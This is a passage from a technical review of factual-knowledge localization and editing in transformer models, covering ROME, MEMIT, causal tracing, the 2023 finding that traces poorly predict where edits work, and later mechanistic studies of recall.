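Fine-tuning changed the target fact but also changed the model's predictions about similar subjects. Constrained fine-tuning left most of those predictions intact but often failed on paraphrases. ROME did well on both measures, lowering the neighbourhood score by only 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-J it scored 99.9 on efficacy, 99.1 on paraphrases and 78.9 on neighbourhood prompts, compared with a neighbourhood score of 83.0 for the unedited model.

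After a ROME edit in GPT-2 XL, the new object's probability exceeded the true one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points for the edit prompt and 62.7 for the paraphrases, so the measures' leniency does not explain ROME's advantage.

Editing knowledge neurons barely changed anything in GPT-2 XL, although Dai and colleagues had used the method to make BERT give the intended answer for about a third of their facts. This comparison is less even than the others, because Meng and colleagues searched for the best layer for fine-tuning but ran a third-party version of the knowledge-neuron method with its default settings, on a kind of model on which Dai and colleagues had not tested it. The result shows that the method does not transfer easily to GPT-2 XL, but it is weaker evidence about whether single neurons express facts there.

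Longer passages suggest that some edits change more than the completion of one prompt. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, GPT-2 XL generated text placing it "right across from St. Peter's Basilica". Another edit made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, and one continuation then described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office, an example of essence drift. Fifteen volunteers compared passages for 50 edits and were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as constrained fine-tuning's when judging which was more consistent with the new fact, though they found ROME's somewhat less fluent. Each edit also works in only one direction, so a model edited to place a tower in a new city needs a separate edit for the reverse statement.

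The code behind these results did not quite match the published formula. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that it used the averaged key in some places and the key without prefixes, k₀, in others:

added matrix = (v − Wk₀) (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk₀)

This still maps k₀ exactly to v. But the two keys in the denominator now differ, so the denominator can come close to zero and make the update enormous. Using the averaged key throughout gave scores of 99.0, 95.8 and 76.4 for 5,000 separate edits in GPT-2 XL, compared with 99.9, 96.4 and 75.8 for the released code. In GPT-J the paraphrase score rose by three points and the neighbourhood score by five. The error thus hardly affects the evidence from single edits, but it matters for long series of edits.

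### Reading the sweep over layers and tokens

Meng and colleagues next applied ROME at every combination of layer and token in GPT-2 XL, taking the key from the chosen token, and averaged the scores over facts. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where paraphrase and neighbourhood scores peaked in the middle layers and generalization was highest at the 18th layer. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, harmed predictions about similar subjects, or both.

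They also edited attention by fine-tuning the query, key and value matrices of all heads in layer 33, where the attention effects at the late site are centred. The edited model repeated the new fact when given the original prompt, but not when given paraphrases of it. When asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it still described a symbol of France in Paris.

Meng et al. took these results as confirmation of the localized factual association hypothesis. Tracing and editing identified the same token and depth, since the MLP effects in the traces also peaked at the 18th layer. They argued that a single new key-value pair in an MLP layer would not be expected to act as a general fact about the subject if MLP layers merely passed the subject on for another component to look up. They concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores factual associations.

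The sweep shows that the middle MLP layers are good places to write a new answer. It is weaker evidence about where training put the old one, because edits could work best in these layers even if they had not contributed "Seattle" before. In the lowest layers, the state at "le" may not yet identify the whole name, so an edit there would respond to the wrong texts. In the highest layers, a change at "le" comes too late, because attention has already carried information about the tower to the end of the prompt. The agreement is also between two averages, which can peak together even if, for individual facts, the layer with the strongest trace is not the best one to edit.

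ROME also leaves an unusual pattern in the matrix it edits. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used singular value decomposition to split edited matrices into rank-one components, ordered by size. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 means identical directions). The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several of the largest components.

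Deleting the 11 largest components restored GPT-2 XL's original next word for 94.5 per cent of 310 edits, without any information about the edit. The best figures were 80 per cent for GPT-J and Llama 3 and 63 per cent for Qwen2.5. So the old answer had usually survived in the rest of the network, masked by a large addition. Only a few components of any matrix can be its largest, so facts from training cannot all be stored this way. A successful ROME edit is therefore a poor model of how training stores a fact.

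### The conjecture that middle layers are interchangeable

Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact. They based this on *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* (2021), in which Zhao, Pascual and colleagues swapped layers of BERT-base and measured its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows logically from another. Swapping two adjacent layers lowered accuracy by only about 2 per cent on average, from a baseline of 80.14 per cent, and swaps over longer distances generally did more harm. Zhao and colleagues attributed BERT's tolerance of swaps mainly to the fact that each layer only adds to a running sum.

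That supports the conjecture indirectly. The experiment used a masked model and a task that did not test factual recall, and it moved whole layers, including attention. Because both layers stay in the network after a swap, the result shows that their order matters little, but it does not show that one layer could take over what another holds.

ROME tests part of the conjecture directly, since Meng and colleagues could write nearly all of 7,500 new facts into a single layer, the 18th. Where the model originally held a fact did not seem to limit where they could write its replacement. But if any middle layer can hold any fact, a successful edit at the 18th layer cannot show which layer held the old one. The conjecture is still consistent with the claim that facts are stored in the middle MLP layers as a group.

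### MEMIT and thousands of edits

ROME inserts one fact at a time. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended it to many facts at once with MEMIT, which spreads each change over a range of layers. Meng and colleagues chose the range by repeating the freezing experiment on 501 facts in GPT-J. The gap between traces with and without working MLP layers shrank after layer 8, so they edited layers 3 to 8. In GPT-NeoX they edited layers 6 to 10.

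For each new fact, MEMIT first finds a hidden state z that makes the model give the new answer. This state is at the last subject token, after the highest layer to be edited. MEMIT then edits the layers from lowest to highest. In GPT-J, layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference between the current state and z, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after editing each layer, because a change in one layer alters the keys in those above it.

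Within a layer, the update covers all the new facts together:

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and each column of R is the value the layer should return for that key minus the value it returns now. C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant that sets how strongly the update protects old outputs. The constant is 15,000 for GPT-J. A larger constant improves specificity and fluency but makes the model recall the new facts less reliably.

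*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, to preserve old outputs and memorize new ones. ROME requires the new pair to hold exactly, whereas MEMIT minimizes squared error over old and new pairs. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT's formula would send the key (1,0) to (0.5,0.5), halfway between its old value (1,0) and the requested (0,1). Compromising in this way allows many edits to be made to one matrix. For a small number of edits, ROME generalized better to paraphrases but had slightly lower specificity.

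The evaluation of GPT-J after 10,000 CounterFact edits included fluency, which measures the variety of word sequences in generated text and falls when a model repeats itself.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |
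| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |

ROME worked well up to ten edits and degraded from 32. At 10,000 edits, its three scores were close to 50 per cent, about what choosing at random between the two objects would produce. Fine-tuning kept the new facts but severely damaged the model's text, as its low fluency score shows. MEMIT kept most of the new facts and most of the fluency, but its score on similar subjects fell by almost ten points. In GPT-NeoX, MEMIT scored 97.2 for efficacy, 82.2 for paraphrases and 70.8 for neighbourhood, where the unedited model scored 81.6.

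Meng and colleagues also inserted 10,000 true answers from zsRE, counting an edit as successful only if the new answer was the model's top prediction. MEMIT raised GPT-J's accuracy from 26.4 to 96.7 per cent on the edit prompts and from 25.8 to 89.7 per cent on paraphrases, while accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. In another trial they wrote the results of the November 2022 United States elections into GPT-J, and the edits scored 100 per cent on efficacy and 94 per cent on paraphrases.

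The error in ROME's code caused part of its failure over long series of edits. Gupta and colleagues made 5,000 edits to GPT-J one after another. The released code ended with scores of 62.4, 59.1 and 52.1, and the corrected version with 97.9, 96.2 and 59.5. The corrected ROME retains its edits, but it damages facts about similar subjects far more than MEMIT did with twice as many edits in the same model.

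MEMIT's layer comparisons also bear on the conjecture. In GPT-J, editing more of the middle layers improved efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores together, while editing a set of late MLP layers or editing attention did much worse. These results support a difference between middle and late layers and show that the edit for a new fact can be spread across several middle layers. They do not test whether each middle layer works equally well on its own, and ROME's sweep in GPT-2 XL, which peaked at the 18th layer, suggests that they are not quite equal.

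## Where a fact is traced and where an edit works, 2023

The strongest traces and the most successful edits had both been in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, but only on average over many facts. If tracing finds the layers where a model stores a fact, a fact with a strong trace at layer 6 should be easier to rewrite at layer 6 than a fact whose trace peaks at layer 18. Hase and colleagues tested this prediction fact by fact and found almost no relationship between the strength of a fact's trace at a layer and the success of an edit there.

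### 652 facts in GPT-J

The experiments started with about a tenth of CounterFact and kept only the facts that GPT-J already knew, because a fact the model doesn't know can't be located in it. A fact counted as known if the correct object appeared in the first 36 tokens GPT-J generated after the prompt. This left 652 facts, about a third of the sample.

For each fact, they restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers at a time and recorded the fractional tracing effect, the share of the lost probability that returned. A trace gives one such number for every token and layer. Hase and colleagues kept the largest number at each layer, which reduces a fact's trace to a single curve over GPT-J's 28 layers. Many curves peaked outside layers 4 to 9, the range that MEMIT edits in this model, and some peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. (They number layers from 1.)

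They then used ROME to write a false object into the model, editing layer 6, the default, and separately layers 1, 5, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Their main measure of edit success was the rewrite score:

rewrite score = (P(false object) after − P(false object) before) / (1 − P(false object) before)

The denominator is the largest possible increase in probability. If an edit raised the probability of "Paris" for the Space Needle from 0.02 to 0.90, the score would be 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90. The score is stricter than CounterFact's efficacy measure, which only compares the probabilities of the two objects.

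### What predicted a successful edit

At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger trace there were very slightly harder to rewrite. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also fitted linear regressions that predict the rewrite score of each edit, and compared them by R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

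An R² of 0 means that a regression predicts no better than the average score would, and 1 means that it predicts every score exactly. A regression on the edited layer alone, which predicts the average score at that layer, had an R² of 0.947. A regression on the tracing effect alone had an R² of 0.016. Using both, with a separate slope for the tracing effect at each layer, gave an R² of 0.948. Once the layer is known, the trace of the individual fact accounts for another 0.1 per cent of the variance in edit success.

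R² does not indicate the direction of a relationship, so a trace that predicted worse edits would raise it as much as one that predicted better edits.

### Five editing problems

Causal tracing and ROME differ in several ways that might explain the mismatch. Tracing starts from a noisy subject and raises the probability of the true answer, whereas ROME starts from a normal prompt and raises the probability of a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore varied the editing problem. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the five versions were:

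- Error injection makes the model answer "Sweden". This is the usual ROME problem.
- Tracing reversal makes the model give whatever answer it gave when the subject was noisy.
- Fact erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact amplification raises the probability of "Spain" further, which is possible because the model is often far from certain of answers it gets right.
- Fact forcing adds noise to the subject, as in tracing, and changes the weights until the model answers "Spain" anyway. It has little practical use, but it resembles tracing most closely.

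The study used four methods to solve each problem. ROME edited one layer, MEMIT spread its change over five, and constrained fine-tuning changed one layer in one version and five adjacent layers in the other. The five-layer edits could cover exactly the layers that the tracing window had restored.

The table gives the percentage of variance in the rewrite score that the choice of layer explains, followed by the percentage points that the tracing effect adds.

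| Problem | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 75.6 (+0.2) | 77.5 (+0.2) | 94.7 (+0.1) | 67.7 (+0.1) |
| Tracing reversal | 6.7 (+0.0) | 75.1 (+0.1) | 29.4 (+1.5) | 21.2 (+0.6) |
| Fact erasure | 64.3 (+0.3) | 69.8 (+0.2) | 85.7 (+0.0) | 92.5 (+0.0) |
| Fact amplification | 38.3 (+1.0) | 42.4 (+1.1) | 88.0 (+0.0) | 90.5 (+0.1) |
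| Fact forcing | 69.7 (+2.7) | 63.4 (+3.2) | 42.2 (+0.3) | 34.5 (+0.9) |

The largest gain was 3.2 points, for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where the relationship was visibly positive at many layers. Hase and colleagues attribute this to the noisy input, because problems that differ only in the target answer, or in whether the edit raises or lowers its probability, gave similar results. Even here, they found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the traces to choose a layer. Matching the edited layers to the traced ones also made little difference.

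### How much was there to explain?

ROME's average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other tested layer except the last. If nearly every edit succeeds, the scores vary too little for any measurement to predict which edits will do better, so a correlation near zero is weak evidence about whether traces are informative.

The regression on tracing effects alone had a typical error of 0.315 and an R² of 0.016, which implies that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. That is close to the spread that would result if eight layers scored about 0.98 and one scored about zero. The R² of 0.947 for ROME therefore mostly reflects the failure of edits to layer 28, the last layer. These edits fail because no attention follows that layer to carry the change to the end of the prompt. In this experiment, the choice of layer matters for ROME mainly because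 of this failure.

The other methods and problems provide a better test. In seven of the 20 combinations in the table, the layer explains less than half of the variance, yet the traces add at most 1.5 points. Tracing helps most in five-layer fine-tuning for fact forcing, where it explains about a tenth of the 36.6 per cent of variance that the layer leaves unexplained. A low R² for the layer can also mean that scores barely varied, so the seven cases are not equally informative. But in error injection with one-layer fine-tuning, a standard editing problem, the layer leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained and tracing adds only 0.2 points.

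Tracing also predicted other measures of edit success poorly. For ROME's ordinary edits, the edited layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variance in the score on paraphrased prompts, and adding the tracing results explained another 2.4 points. When Hase and colleagues averaged the scores for the original prompt, paraphrases and similar subjects, the relationship with the trace was somewhat negative at most layers. Although the ceiling in ROME's scores weakens the headline figures, these results do not support the prediction that edits work best where the trace is strong.

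The regressions have no term for the individual fact, so a fact that is hard to rewrite at every layer adds scatter that tracing could not be expected to explain. They also don't directly compare the layer where a fact's trace peaks with the layer where that fact is easiest to edit.

### Checks on the result

Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with several changes:

- On zsRE, the layer explained 79.5 per cent of the variance in ROME's rewrite score and tracing alone explained 4.2 per cent.
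- In GPT-2 XL, tracing added at most about 2 points, again for fact forcing.
- A tracing window of ten layers, the size Meng and colleagues had used, gave nearly identical results to a window of five.
- Using the original measures of Meng and colleagues, the plain difference in probabilities instead of the fraction, gave a correlation of −0.006 at layer 6.
- Taking the tracing effect at the last subject token, where ROME makes its edit, instead of the largest effect over all tokens, produced no positive correlation at any layer.
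- Replacing causal tracing with another localization method, which sets MLP outputs at the subject to zero and measures how much of the answer's probability disappears, produced correlations near zero as well.

They also considered whether most facts are spread across so many layers that every edit hits a layer storing part of the fact. To test this, they selected the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, where at most three layers besides the peak reached half of the peak's effect. Tracing added only 0.2 points for ROME on these facts, about the same as before.

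There are reasons to doubt that a single fact's trace is a reasonable measure of where the fact is, as all of these checks assume. The peak depends on the window, because a ten-layer window is cut short at the bottom of the network. The value reported for layer 1 comes from restoring layers 1 to 5, while the value for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, which favours layer 5. Hase and colleagues found that with smaller windows the peaks moved towards the first and last layers.

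The layer where a trace peaks also depends on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring localization and editing, the trace of the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The prompts that peaked at layers 16 and 20 both begin with "The Eiffel Tower", so in an autoregressive model the clean hidden states at the name are identical in both. The difference between their peaks must come from how the model uses those states in processing the rest of the prompt, or from the random noise, and not from a change in where the fact is stored.

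The 2023 result can be read in two ways. Hase and colleagues assume that the traces correctly locate each fact and that edits succeed wherever the fact is. But if the trace of one prompt is a noisy measure, it will correlate weakly with anything else, even if the underlying quantities are related. Their data can't fully separate these readings. On either one, tracing a single fact doesn't help in choosing which layer to edit.

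### How averages can agree when individual facts do not

An invented example with two facts and three groups of layers shows how the measurements of Hase and colleagues and those of Meng and colleagues can both be right.

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing effect, fact A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Tracing effect, fact B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average tracing effect | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
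| Rewrite score, either fact | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.8 |

Averaged over the two facts, tracing and editing agree perfectly, since the trace peaks in the middle layers and edits also work best there. But neither fact's own trace peaks in the middle layers, and within each group of layers, the fact with the stronger trace is no easier to edit.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, made the comparison missing from the regressions. They used the corrected version of ROME to edit each fact at every layer, then compared the best layer for each fact with a "golden layer", the single layer that worked best on average for all facts in a dataset. For CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, edits succeeded in 100 per cent of cases at each fact's best layer and 98.7 per cent at the golden layer. The gap was similarly small in most other tests, which included Llama 2 and Gemma 3. The largest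 gaps were on WikiBio, a dataset with much longer texts, where Gemma 3 scored 93.0 per cent with each fact's best layer and 85.4 per cent with the golden layer. Even these gaps probably overstate the benefit of choosing a layer for each fact, because picking the best of dozens of attempts also benefits from luck.

The golden layers differed between models but were largely the same across datasets. This suggests that a layer's suitability for editing depends more on the model's architecture and training than on where the model stores a given fact. On zsRE, editing random layers of GPT-2 XL gave 85.4 per cent success, compared with 98.5 per cent for layers that Datta and colleagues chose with a gradient-based method.

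Layer Gradient Analysis takes a small sample of facts and computes two gradients for each layer's weights, one from the old answer and one from the new. It multiplies the two gradients entry by entry, adds up the products over all facts in the sample, and selects the layer with the highest total. The layers it chose usually did better than those chosen by causal tracing, by an average of 1.9 per cent on a combined score in GPT-2 XL. Tracing did better than a random choice, so its average carries some information about where to edit, though less than a method designed for the purpose. The difference was larger on WikiBio, where the golden layer of GPT-2 XL reached 82.6 per cent and the layer chosen by tracing reached 68.9 per cent.

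Even on average, the agreement between tracing and editing depends on the model. Park and Jo compared the average trace at each layer with the average success of edits there in two masked diffusion models. The two had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working well in layers whose traces had weakened. Two other localization methods, one based on gradients and one that disables MLP layers, agreed closely with causal tracing in both models, so the choice of localization method does not explain the mismatch in Dream.

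Researchers still use averaged tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), a study of editing in six versions of three models, traced 100 CounterFact prompts in each version and edited the contiguous block of layers with the largest total effect. It interpreted a concentrated trace as a sign of "highly localized factual storage, favorable for precise editing". The 2023 experiments do not support this inference for individual facts, although choosing a block from averages may still work reasonably well.

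### "Many layers could store a fact"

Hase and colleagues asked why edits succeed at layers where the fact does not appear to be stored. They suggest that a large enough addition to the hidden state at one layer could outweigh the contributions of five or ten earlier or later layers. On this view, many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so.

Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where a fact is traced is not a reliable guide to where an edit works. This is much less surprising if Meng and colleagues were right to conjecture in 2022 that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact, because the layer that holds the old fact would then be no better a place to write the new one. In that case, the 2023 result conflicts mainly with the practice of using traces to choose layers. The conjecture covered only middle layers, however, and Meng and colleagues' sweep had shown that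 edits outside them generalize worse. Hase and colleagues' rewrite scores were high from layer 1 to layer 25, but the rewrite score tests only the prompt used for the edit, so it does not measure generalization.

The two groups also drew opposite conclusions from Zhao and colleagues' layer swaps in BERT. Meng and colleagues cited them as evidence that the order of layers hardly matters, while Hase and colleagues cited them as evidence that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. Hase and colleagues said that their own hypothesis would therefore be surprising if true. Both readings have some basis, since the harm generally grew with the distance between the swapped layers.

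Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, proposed a more detailed mechanism. An MLP layer in a GPT-2 model has four times as many neurons as its output has numbers. At least three quarters of the dimensions of its neurons' activity therefore have no effect on its output, because the output matrix W_out maps them to zero. These ignored dimensions can still contain information. Makelov and colleagues describe how an intervention can exploit this:

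1. Let u be a direction in the neurons' activity that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum but that W_out maps to zero.
2. Let w be a direction that would push the answer towards "Rome" if it became active, but whose activity is the same for both buildings.
3. Combine them into v = (u + w)/√2, and copy the activity along v from the prompt about the Colosseum into the prompt about the Eiffel Tower.
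4. If the two prompts differ by d along u, this adds (d/2)(u + w) to the neurons' activity. W_out removes the part along u, and the part along w pushes the answer towards "Rome".

The layer now appears to hold the building's location, although in normal operation its output did not depend on the building along either direction. The patch has connected information that had no effect on the layer's output to a pathway that was inactive. Makelov and colleagues call this an illusion produced by activating a dormant pathway. They used gradient descent to find such directions for pairs of facts, and the patches changed the model's answers. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that W_out maps to zero, and also when they patched the layer's whole activity instead of one direction.

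A ROME edit can use the same pathway, because the edit's key can be a pattern of neuron activity that the original layer did not use. Makelov and colleagues replaced ROME edits in GPT-2 XL with interventions along a single direction and got nearly the same effect. When they removed the part of the direction that W_out ignores, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. They argue that the necessary directions exist in most MLP layers between the point where the model has identified the subject and the point where it uses the information, which would explain why edits work across so many layers. However, their replacement matched ROME closely only in layers 20 to 35, above the default layer that Meng and colleagues edited, so it is less certain that edits at that layer work this way.

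As Makelov and colleagues point out, this doesn't make ROME a bad editing method, because an edit is supposed to change how the model works. But a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer held the original fact. Redundant storage, which later studies examined directly, could also explain why edits work across such a wide range of layers.

### Does a successful edit show where a fact was?

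Many localization studies end by changing the component they identified and checking that the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Dai and colleagues did this with knowledge neurons, and Meng and colleagues with MLP layers. Hase and colleagues point out that this check does not establish whether edits succeed in proportion to the strength of the localization, whether the component is necessary for the change, or whether editing other components would have worked as well or better. They conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. On this view, a successful edit adds no support to a claim about location, and a failed edit does not refute it.

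Successful edits may still be evidence of where a fact is stored if edits elsewhere fail. Hase and colleagues accept that causal tracing drew attention to the last subject token, and that ROME works better on average when it takes its key from that token than from others. They add that this comparison also rests on averages, and that a test on individual facts would be stronger. They also accept that editing experiments worked better on MLP weights than on attention, a question tracing alone had not settled. The failure of edits at other sites shows that these are better places for ROME to write. This may be because the state at the last subject token is the earliest to identify the whole name, whether or not the model retrieves the fact there.

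Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined whether a behaviour can be localized by showing that edits at a chosen location work much better than edits elsewhere. They studied truthfulness rather than single facts. Earlier work had trained linear probes on the outputs of all 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B, a chat model, to separate true from false answers. Adding a fixed vector to the output of each of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this and compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the selected heads worked far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing the random sets often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

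Wang and Veitch suspected that the comparison was unfair, because the same activations determined both which heads to select and which vectors to add, so heads with poor probes would get poor vectors. To look for the best possible edit at each set of heads, they trained a rank-one change to the matrices that process the heads' outputs, restricted to the chosen heads, using pairs of true and false answers to make the true ones more probable. The selected heads now did about as well as training the same matrices for all heads in the model, but random heads were often just as good. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 randomly sampled heads one at a time. Five of these heads, none of which had an accurate probe, matched the result for the full model.

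The probed heads kept a small advantage when the model had to choose between given answers instead of writing its own, so they may differ in some way. But a well-optimized edit could produce the behaviour from many places, and the original difference between selected and random heads came largely from weak edits. ROME is also an optimized edit, and the experiment shows that such edits can succeed at a location for reasons unrelated to what was there before. It does not show that facts are as widely accessible as truthfulness, because truthfulness is a general tendency that affects many answers and a fact is a single association.

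Wang and Veitch distinguish weaker and stronger claims that a behaviour is localized. The weakest means only that an edit at the location can change the behaviour, which a successful edit proves by definition. The strongest means that the location is unique or at least necessary, which one would need to monitor a model by watching a few heads. They allow that useful definitions may lie in between, but see none that is compatible with a random location working equally well. By this standard, a high edit score at the traced layer is not enough to show that a fact is localized there. An experimenter would also have to show that equally strong edits at other layers fail, or that removing the traced component destroys the fact.

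One response is to change what counts as a good edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) separates two kinds of localization for removing or replacing facts. Causal tracing and similar methods find the components with the strongest effect on the output. The other kind, called fact lookup, looks for the MLP layers that add the fact to the subject's representation. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, these are the layers where linear probes for the sport quickly become more accurate. An edit guided by effects on the output may suppress the answer to one type of question while the model still gives it when asked in other ways. The rewrite score would not show this because it covers a single prompt. Hase and colleagues' negative result therefore applies to the kinds of edit success they measured, and leaves open whether better localization would make edits more thorough.

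A more direct test needs facts whose location is known in advance. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that remove knowledge from models, fixes which parameters will hold a piece of information before training the model on it. *LACUNA* argues that using an attribution method to define the true location would be circular, because a second localization method could then only agree or disagree with the first. Fixing the location in advance allows a localization method to be scored against a known answer, which neither causal tracing nor editing can supply for ordinary facts. However, a method that finds facts confined to chosen parameters may do worse on facts that ordinary training has placed without that constraint.

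Hase and colleagues limited their 2023 experiments to two autoregressive models, the larger with six billion parameters, and short prompts from two datasets. They tested MLP edits and localization at the level of whole layers, and they caution against extending their conclusions to larger models or other methods.

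## Recall as a sequence of steps, 2023 to 2025

Hase and colleagues had shown that a trace of a fact is a poor guide to where an edit will work. This left open what happens inside a model between the subject's name and the answer. Motivated by the discrepancy between tracing and editing, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how information moves through the network instead of where it is stored. Because only attention moves information between tokens, they looked for the layers where this happens.

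### Blocking attention between tokens

Attention knockout cuts the links, or "edges", through which one token position draws on another. To cut an edge in a given layer, the experimenter sets its attention score to minus infinity in every head, as autoregressive models already do for later tokens. If cutting the edges from the final "of" to "Space", "Need" and "le" in certain layers lowers the probability of "Seattle", then information about the Space Needle normally moves directly to the end of the prompt in those layers.

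Geva and colleagues used CounterFact prompts that the models completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. They blocked the last token's attention to parts of the prompt in windows of nine adjacent layers in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent, with the strongest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and the critical layers came earlier. In the running example, "of" would thus receive information from "is in the city of" before it receives any about the tower. The same order appeared when the relation came before the subject in the prompt.

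A knockout detects only direct movement. Information about the tower could pass to "city" in a low layer and from there to "of", and blocking the direct edge in a later layer would not stop it. Using windows of layers reduces this leakage but does not eliminate it.

### Enriching the subject and extracting the attribute

To find out what the state at the last subject token contains when attention reads it, Geva and colleagues multiplied the state by the unembedding matrix and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For Joe Montana, a former American football quarterback, GPT-J's tokens at layer 22 included "football", "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Their attributes rate is the share of the 50 tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. At the last subject token, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent, well above the rate at other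 positions. The average of the embeddings of the name's tokens had a rate of only 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 XL and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J, so later layers must supply most of these words.

In GPT-2 XL, the early MLP layers supply most of the attributes that build up at the last subject token, a process Geva and colleagues call subject enrichment. When they set the MLP outputs at that token to zero for ten consecutive early layers, the attributes rate at layer 40 fell by about 88 per cent. Doing the same to the attention outputs lowered it by less than 30 per cent. However, Choe and colleagues used the same measure to argue that early attention matters more in Qwen models.

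A high attributes rate shows that a state favours words connected with the subject, but not that it contains facts. In GPT-2 XL, the tokens favoured for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Jakarta" and "Indonesia" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand".

Only one of these attributes answers the prompt. To find where the model selects it, Geva and colleagues multiplied each attention layer's output at the last token by the embedding matrix. They counted an "extraction event" if the top token matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, attention outputs produced an event in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of the prompts, and MLP outputs did so for 31.3 per cent. The researchers then repeated the test while blocking parts of the prompt.

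| Positions the last token could not attend to | Prompts with an extraction event in attention (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 68.2 |
| All except the last subject token and itself | 44.4 |
| Last subject token | 37.7 |
| All tokens outside the subject | 31.5 |
| All subject tokens | 30.2 |

Extraction therefore depends on the subject and the rest of the prompt. It also depends on enrichment of the subject's state. Giving the later attention layers the subject's state from an early layer lowered the extraction rate by up to 50 per cent, whereas using early states of the other words lowered it less.

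On average, the answer ranked about 1,000th among the tokens that the subject's state favoured, but by definition it ranked first in the attention output that extracted it. Geva and colleagues concluded that attention picks out an attribute rather than passing on the state's top-ranked token. They also found that some heads encode particular associations in their weights. In 30.2 per cent of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, at least one head's weights ranked the answer among the top ten outputs for a token of the subject's name. This check is approximate because it applies the weights to the embeddings of the name's tokens, whereas the heads receive enriched states.

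### How far this agrees with causal tracing

Unlike causal tracing, attention knockout does not add noise to the subject's embeddings. Its findings still point to the same early site, and they are consistent with Meng and colleagues' hypothesis that attention carries the result to the end of the prompt.

Geva and colleagues added a sequence of steps to the hypothesis of Meng and colleagues. The subject's state accumulates many attributes before the relation can affect it, information from the relation reaches the last token, and attention then extracts the requested attribute. Meng and colleagues had placed the associations in a range of middle MLP layers, but the zeroing experiments showed that the early layers matter greatly too. Meng and colleagues had also described attention as copying what the MLP layers recalled, whereas Geva and colleagues gave it a part in choosing the attribute,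 and possibly in storing it.

Like the freezing experiment in causal tracing, the zeroing experiments do not show whether the MLP layers recall facts or only recognize the name.

### Relations as linear maps

If the subject's state contains many attributes, each relation needs some operation that reads out the right one. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, found that for many relations this operation is close to a single matrix multiplication plus a constant vector:

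o ≈ β W s + b

Here, s is the state at the last subject token after some middle layer, and o is the final state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the object. Each relation has its own matrix W and vector b, so a single pair for "plays the instrument" should map Miles Davis to "trumpet" and Cat Stevens to "guitar". The number β is the same for every relation in a given model.

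Hernandez and colleagues did not train W on examples, as one would train a linear probe. They derived it from the model:

1. They took eight subject–object pairs for a relation and built a prompt for each, with the other seven pairs in front as examples.
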